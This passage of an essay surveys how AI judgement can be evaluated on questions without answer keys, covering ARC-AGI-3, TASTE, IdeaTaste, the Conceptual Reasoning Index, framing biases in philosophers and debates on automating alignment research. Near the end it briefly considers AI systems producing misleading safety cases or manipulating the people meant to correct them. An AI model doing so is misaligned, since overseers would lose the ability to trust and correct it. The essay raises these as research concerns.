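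*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bases its score on efficiency. For each level an AI completes, the benchmark counts the AI's actions, including exploratory ones, and compares the total with a human baseline. A level can score from 0% to 115%. Each game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the overall score is the average across games. A low score can therefore mean that the AI completed few levels or that it needed many more actions than a person.

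When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its actions. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which let it use OpenAI's own features for managing its record of the game so far.

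The gap between those two September scores suggests that the earlier scores may partly reflect difficulty in using feedback the model had already received, rather than an inability to deal with new situations. A model that loses track of what it has tried will waste actions, however well it judges the next one. The rise since March also makes it hard to argue that learned systems can't handle unfamiliar rules.

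Success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system can judge unfamiliar cases without feedback, because players get feedback as they play. A player can press a button, see a block move and revise its idea of the rules a moment later. If its first guess about a game is wrong, it wastes a few actions and lowers its efficiency. The benchmark measures how quickly a player corrects its intuitions but doesn't separately score how good they were at the start.

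Someone could measure that by asking players to predict the effect of each action before they take it, or to commit to a whole plan before they see any results. People would presumably do much worse under those rules too. The charity is in roughly that position, since it has to choose a plan for the whole site before it learns how even the first year affects the coral.

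## Questions that never receive an answer key

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees at once what each action does, and someone will learn what happened to the charity's reef. But observing the reef can never settle whether it was right to replace a wild coral with a bred one. People who value wild species for their own sake can still object if the bred coral thrives, and others can still say the attempt was justified if it dies.

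*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls a question conceptual if nobody can realistically obtain the right answer and there is no widely accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Most of ethics fits this definition, but the question of whether a chemical causes cancer doesn't, because experiments could answer it. Early-stage research often mixes conceptual and empirical questions. For example, an experiment can show that a treatment makes a coral live longer, but it can't show that lifespan is what conservationists should care about.

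A model's confidence is little help with questions that never get an answer key. The label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were about as confident about contested political claims as about arithmetic. The charity could instead check whether the model agrees with experts, whether its answers are consistent with each other, whether they stay the same after rewording and further thought, and how well it does on similar questions with known answers, though any of these checks can mislead.

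### Agreement with experts

AI safety researchers often have to judge proposals about future systems that nobody can test yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which proposals these researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

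The researchers agreed with one another little more than chance would predict in most cases. Before the discussions, members of different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for judgements made with strong confidence. For every other combination of stage and confidence, it was between 42% and 59%. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 comparisons in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with these choices 77% of the time.

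The models agreed with them between 41% and 60% of the time. Claude Fable 5 had the top score, but luck could account for much of it. The comparison included 19 models, and the best of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60% on 92 pairs, since the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about 5 points. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence of skill. One clear cause of errors was that when two proposals answered the same research question, models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points, though this was measured on only 18 pairs.

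Baig and colleagues also classified why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a discussion can correct. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and later experiments may settle some of those. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and no experiment would establish which weights are right.

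Even perfect agreement would only establish that a model shares these researchers' taste. Suppose that each comparison does have a right answer, that the experts choose it with probability q, and that the model agrees with the experts with probability a. The model is right when it agrees with experts who are right or disagrees with experts who are wrong, so

|a + q − 1| ≤ model's accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|.

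If a model agrees with the experts on 60% of questions and the experts are right on 60%, the model's accuracy could be anything from 20% to 100%. It would be 100% if the model disagreed with the experts exactly when they were wrong. A model that always agrees with the experts is as accurate as they are, but nobody can measure that accuracy without an answer key.

Philosophers have sometimes agreed on a view that their successors rejected. Logical positivists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic or can be verified by observation. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog says in *Can AI do philosophy?* that philosophers now plausibly know this view is false. A model graded on its agreement with the logical positivists would have scored well by adopting their mistaken view.

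### Agreement with a research community

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models with whole research communities. They gave AI agents the literature published by the end of 2025 in four areas of computing research and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how much of the content of 2026 papers matched the proposals. A language model broke each idea into parts, such as the problem, the approach and the research plan, and judged which parts matched. Rarer kinds of match counted for more.

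By this measure, other papers from 2026 covered 11% to 14% of a typical paper's content. On average, the agents' proposals covered only 18% as much as those papers did. The proposals shared the community's problems and motivations far more often than its approaches. Most of the six models were small, so leading models might do better.

In this study, proposals that overlapped more with published papers were not always rated higher. In one setup, Llama 4 Scout's proposals covered 6.0% of the content of papers on machine-learning systems, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's covered 0.9%. But when reviewers rated samples of each model's proposals without knowing their source, Llama's had the lowest average, 23 out of 100, and DeepSeek's had the highest, 47. The published papers averaged 49.

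The reviewers mostly didn't think that the proposals matching no paper were good ideas the community had overlooked. They rated these proposals 26 points less likely to succeed than the published papers, compared with 15 points for proposals that did match. These ratings are opinions, though, and reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, which may have lowered their scores.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

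Cooper and colleagues try to make expert agreement more informative by asking people to rate arguments, because people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument works. One of their examples is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

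One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it between 0 and 0.05 out of 1, presumably because reporting a belief doesn't commit anyone to it. They gave at least 0.95 to a critique of the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, rated the strength of the first critique at 0.9. Readers can work out that this rating is a mistake without settling the foundations of ethics.

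The charity could likewise ask its model for arguments about bred corals and check those arguments. But refuting one argument for using the corals would not show that using them is wrong, since another argument might succeed.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) give 60% of the index's weight to a larger set of such ratings. Claude Opus 5 scores 73.6, and they estimate the highest achievable score is about 91. One person rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score partly means agreeing with that person, although other raters agreed fairly well on the arguments they shared.

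### Consistency

Consistency checks make up another 20% of the index. As with forecasts of world events, these checks can expose errors but can't show that an answer is right.

A moral outlook can be consistent and still wrong. Suppose a model judges every case by the rule that only animals with backbones matter morally. Its verdicts on corals, octopuses and fish will never contradict one another. But if the rule is mistaken, reasoning carefully from it will only extend the mistake to more cases.

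### Stability under rewording and reflection

A judgement that changes with irrelevant details is hard to trust, and even experts make such judgements. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used well-known puzzle cases to give the philosophers every chance to avoid errors.

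Researchers asked philosophers and non-philosophers to judge two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In one, flipping a switch sends the boxcar towards one person instead. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker into its path. Of the participants who saw the switch case first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% of those who saw the pushing case first. The researchers found no evidence that the order affected the philosophers less.

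Another puzzle concerned a disease that would kill 800 people. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, while the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save no one. A similar puzzle involved a nuclear accident. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as numbers of people saved, and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described as numbers of deaths.

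Comparing the two groups gives a rare estimate of error without an answer key. Because the philosophers were assigned wordings at random, at least about 47% of them would have chosen differently under the other wording. If one programme is better and the wording is irrelevant, each of these people would answer wrongly under one of the two wordings. Averaged over both wordings, at least about 23% of the answers were therefore wrong, whichever programme is better.

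Some psychologists think the wording may be relevant, because people might read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the same preferences should then appear when people see a second puzzle with the opposite wording. Instead, preferences moved closer to an even split.

Reflection didn't help. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long as the others, or longer, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who said they had expertise in these puzzles, or stable opinions about them, were no less affected. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) found that expertise didn't remove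 a different bias, one related to personality.

These results fit Kahneman and Klein's account, because philosophers get plenty of practice and criticism but no objective feedback on puzzles like these. But they concern quick verdicts on cases, not arguments a philosopher has revised for months. The evidence on general principles is more mixed. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases also changed which principles philosophers endorsed. The later experiment didn't find this effect for the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

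Tests that ask the same question in different wordings are easier to run on a model than on a person, because a fresh copy of the model has no memory of the other wording. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models' stated preferences moved by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the answers from both orders removes that effect, but the average can still be wrong.

A model's answers can also be stable because it is inflexible. If developers trained it always to answer that only animals with backbones matter, rewording the question would make no difference. And some changes of mind are improvements, as when someone hears a good argument for the first time.

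### A record on questions that have answers

Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by Carl Shulman for choosing which AI to trust. Developers would build several highly capable AIs that reason in different ways. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, while others might prefer simple general theories. People would test them all on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy.

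The plan assumes that whatever makes reasoning accurate on checkable questions also makes it accurate on the others. A strong preference for simple theories might violate this assumption, because it could help an AI in physics but lead it to a simple, false theory of ethics, such as that only pleasure matters. Two AIs that start from different moral intuitions could also have identical records in mathematics and science. The tests couldn't distinguish them, just as the charity's records would be the same whether its model was always right or always wrong about warmer reefs.

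In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a model's good record can cover only some of the questions. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes 407 questions with known answers about situations such as dealing with a near-copy of oneself, and Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Cooper and colleagues leave another 130 questions, about a model's attitudes in decision theory, out of the index, presumably because these have no answer key.

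### Whether philosophical skill will lag behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, worries that AI systems will become much better at science and technology than at philosophy. He discusses the problem in Forethought's 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy?*. He argues that people understand fairly well how science works, so they have some idea how to train an AI to do it and how to check the results. They have no comparable understanding of philosophy, and its methods look different, so he doubts that the same techniques will work for both. He also warns, in the discussion of *AI doing philosophy AI generating hands*, that progress on easier problems might give people a false sense of security.

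Dai's case would be weaker if philosophy needed only the general reasoning that science uses. If models trained mainly on checkable work kept getting better at judging philosophical arguments, that would be a sign of this. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, which is some evidence, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training on checkable work.

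Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, proposes that AIs first do the parts that experiments or formal methods can evaluate. People could then use the results to help safely automate the conceptual parts, which are harder to check. This plan requires lessons from the checkable work to carry over to the conceptual work. It would count against the plan if AIs that were reliable on checkable work made errors in the conceptual work that those lessons didn't help anyone find.

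*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly misleading case that a system is safe, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the research. This could happen because some research tasks have no clear criteria for success, and people make systematic errors when judging them.

Carlsmith accepts that ethics may be especially difficult. Researchers can test long-range forecasting methods on shorter or older forecasts whose outcomes are known, but ethics never provides such outcomes. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he compares philosophy to out-of-distribution generalization, because philosophers work out how to extend concepts from familiar cases to strange ones. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do this by default and worries more about whether they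 will do it in ways people would endorse.

He thinks people can often live with this difficulty, because many philosophical mistakes are recoverable and an AI that is unsure can ask. Manipulation is an exception, because an AI with a subtly wrong idea of what counts as manipulation might influence the people who were supposed to correct it.

Carlsmith also thinks some ethical questions may have no objectively correct answer. For those questions, the test may be whether an AI extends people's values as they themselves would on reflection. On that view, agreeing with people is closer to being correct than it is in science, but it still matters whose judgement counts and how much they have reflected. For example, answers that change when the same outcome is described as deaths instead of lives saved are a poor target for an AI to imitate.

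Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic that general competence will transfer. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but gave them a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. People also seem to know things nobody can check, such as that stars still exist after moving permanently out of view. If general reasoning produced this knowledge in people, it might do so in AIs. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

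The argument assumes that people have such knowledge and that AIs would acquire the abilities behind it. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that better reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent while its starting points remained wrong. Large gains on checkable work that left philosophical judgement unchanged would also be evidence against transfer. *IdeaTaste* offers a weak hint of this for research ideas, since the two models from before 2026 matched more of the community's ideas than the four newer ones. But the models differed in many other ways, and matching did not predict quality well.

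He also suggests a ladder, in which philosophers grade AIs on their reasoning and the best of those AIs grade the next generation. This relies on people often being able to recognise better philosophy than they can write. In a Forethought interview, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Graders who mistake confident prose for good reasoning could pass that preference on, and each generation would then get higher marks from the previous one without reasoning any better.
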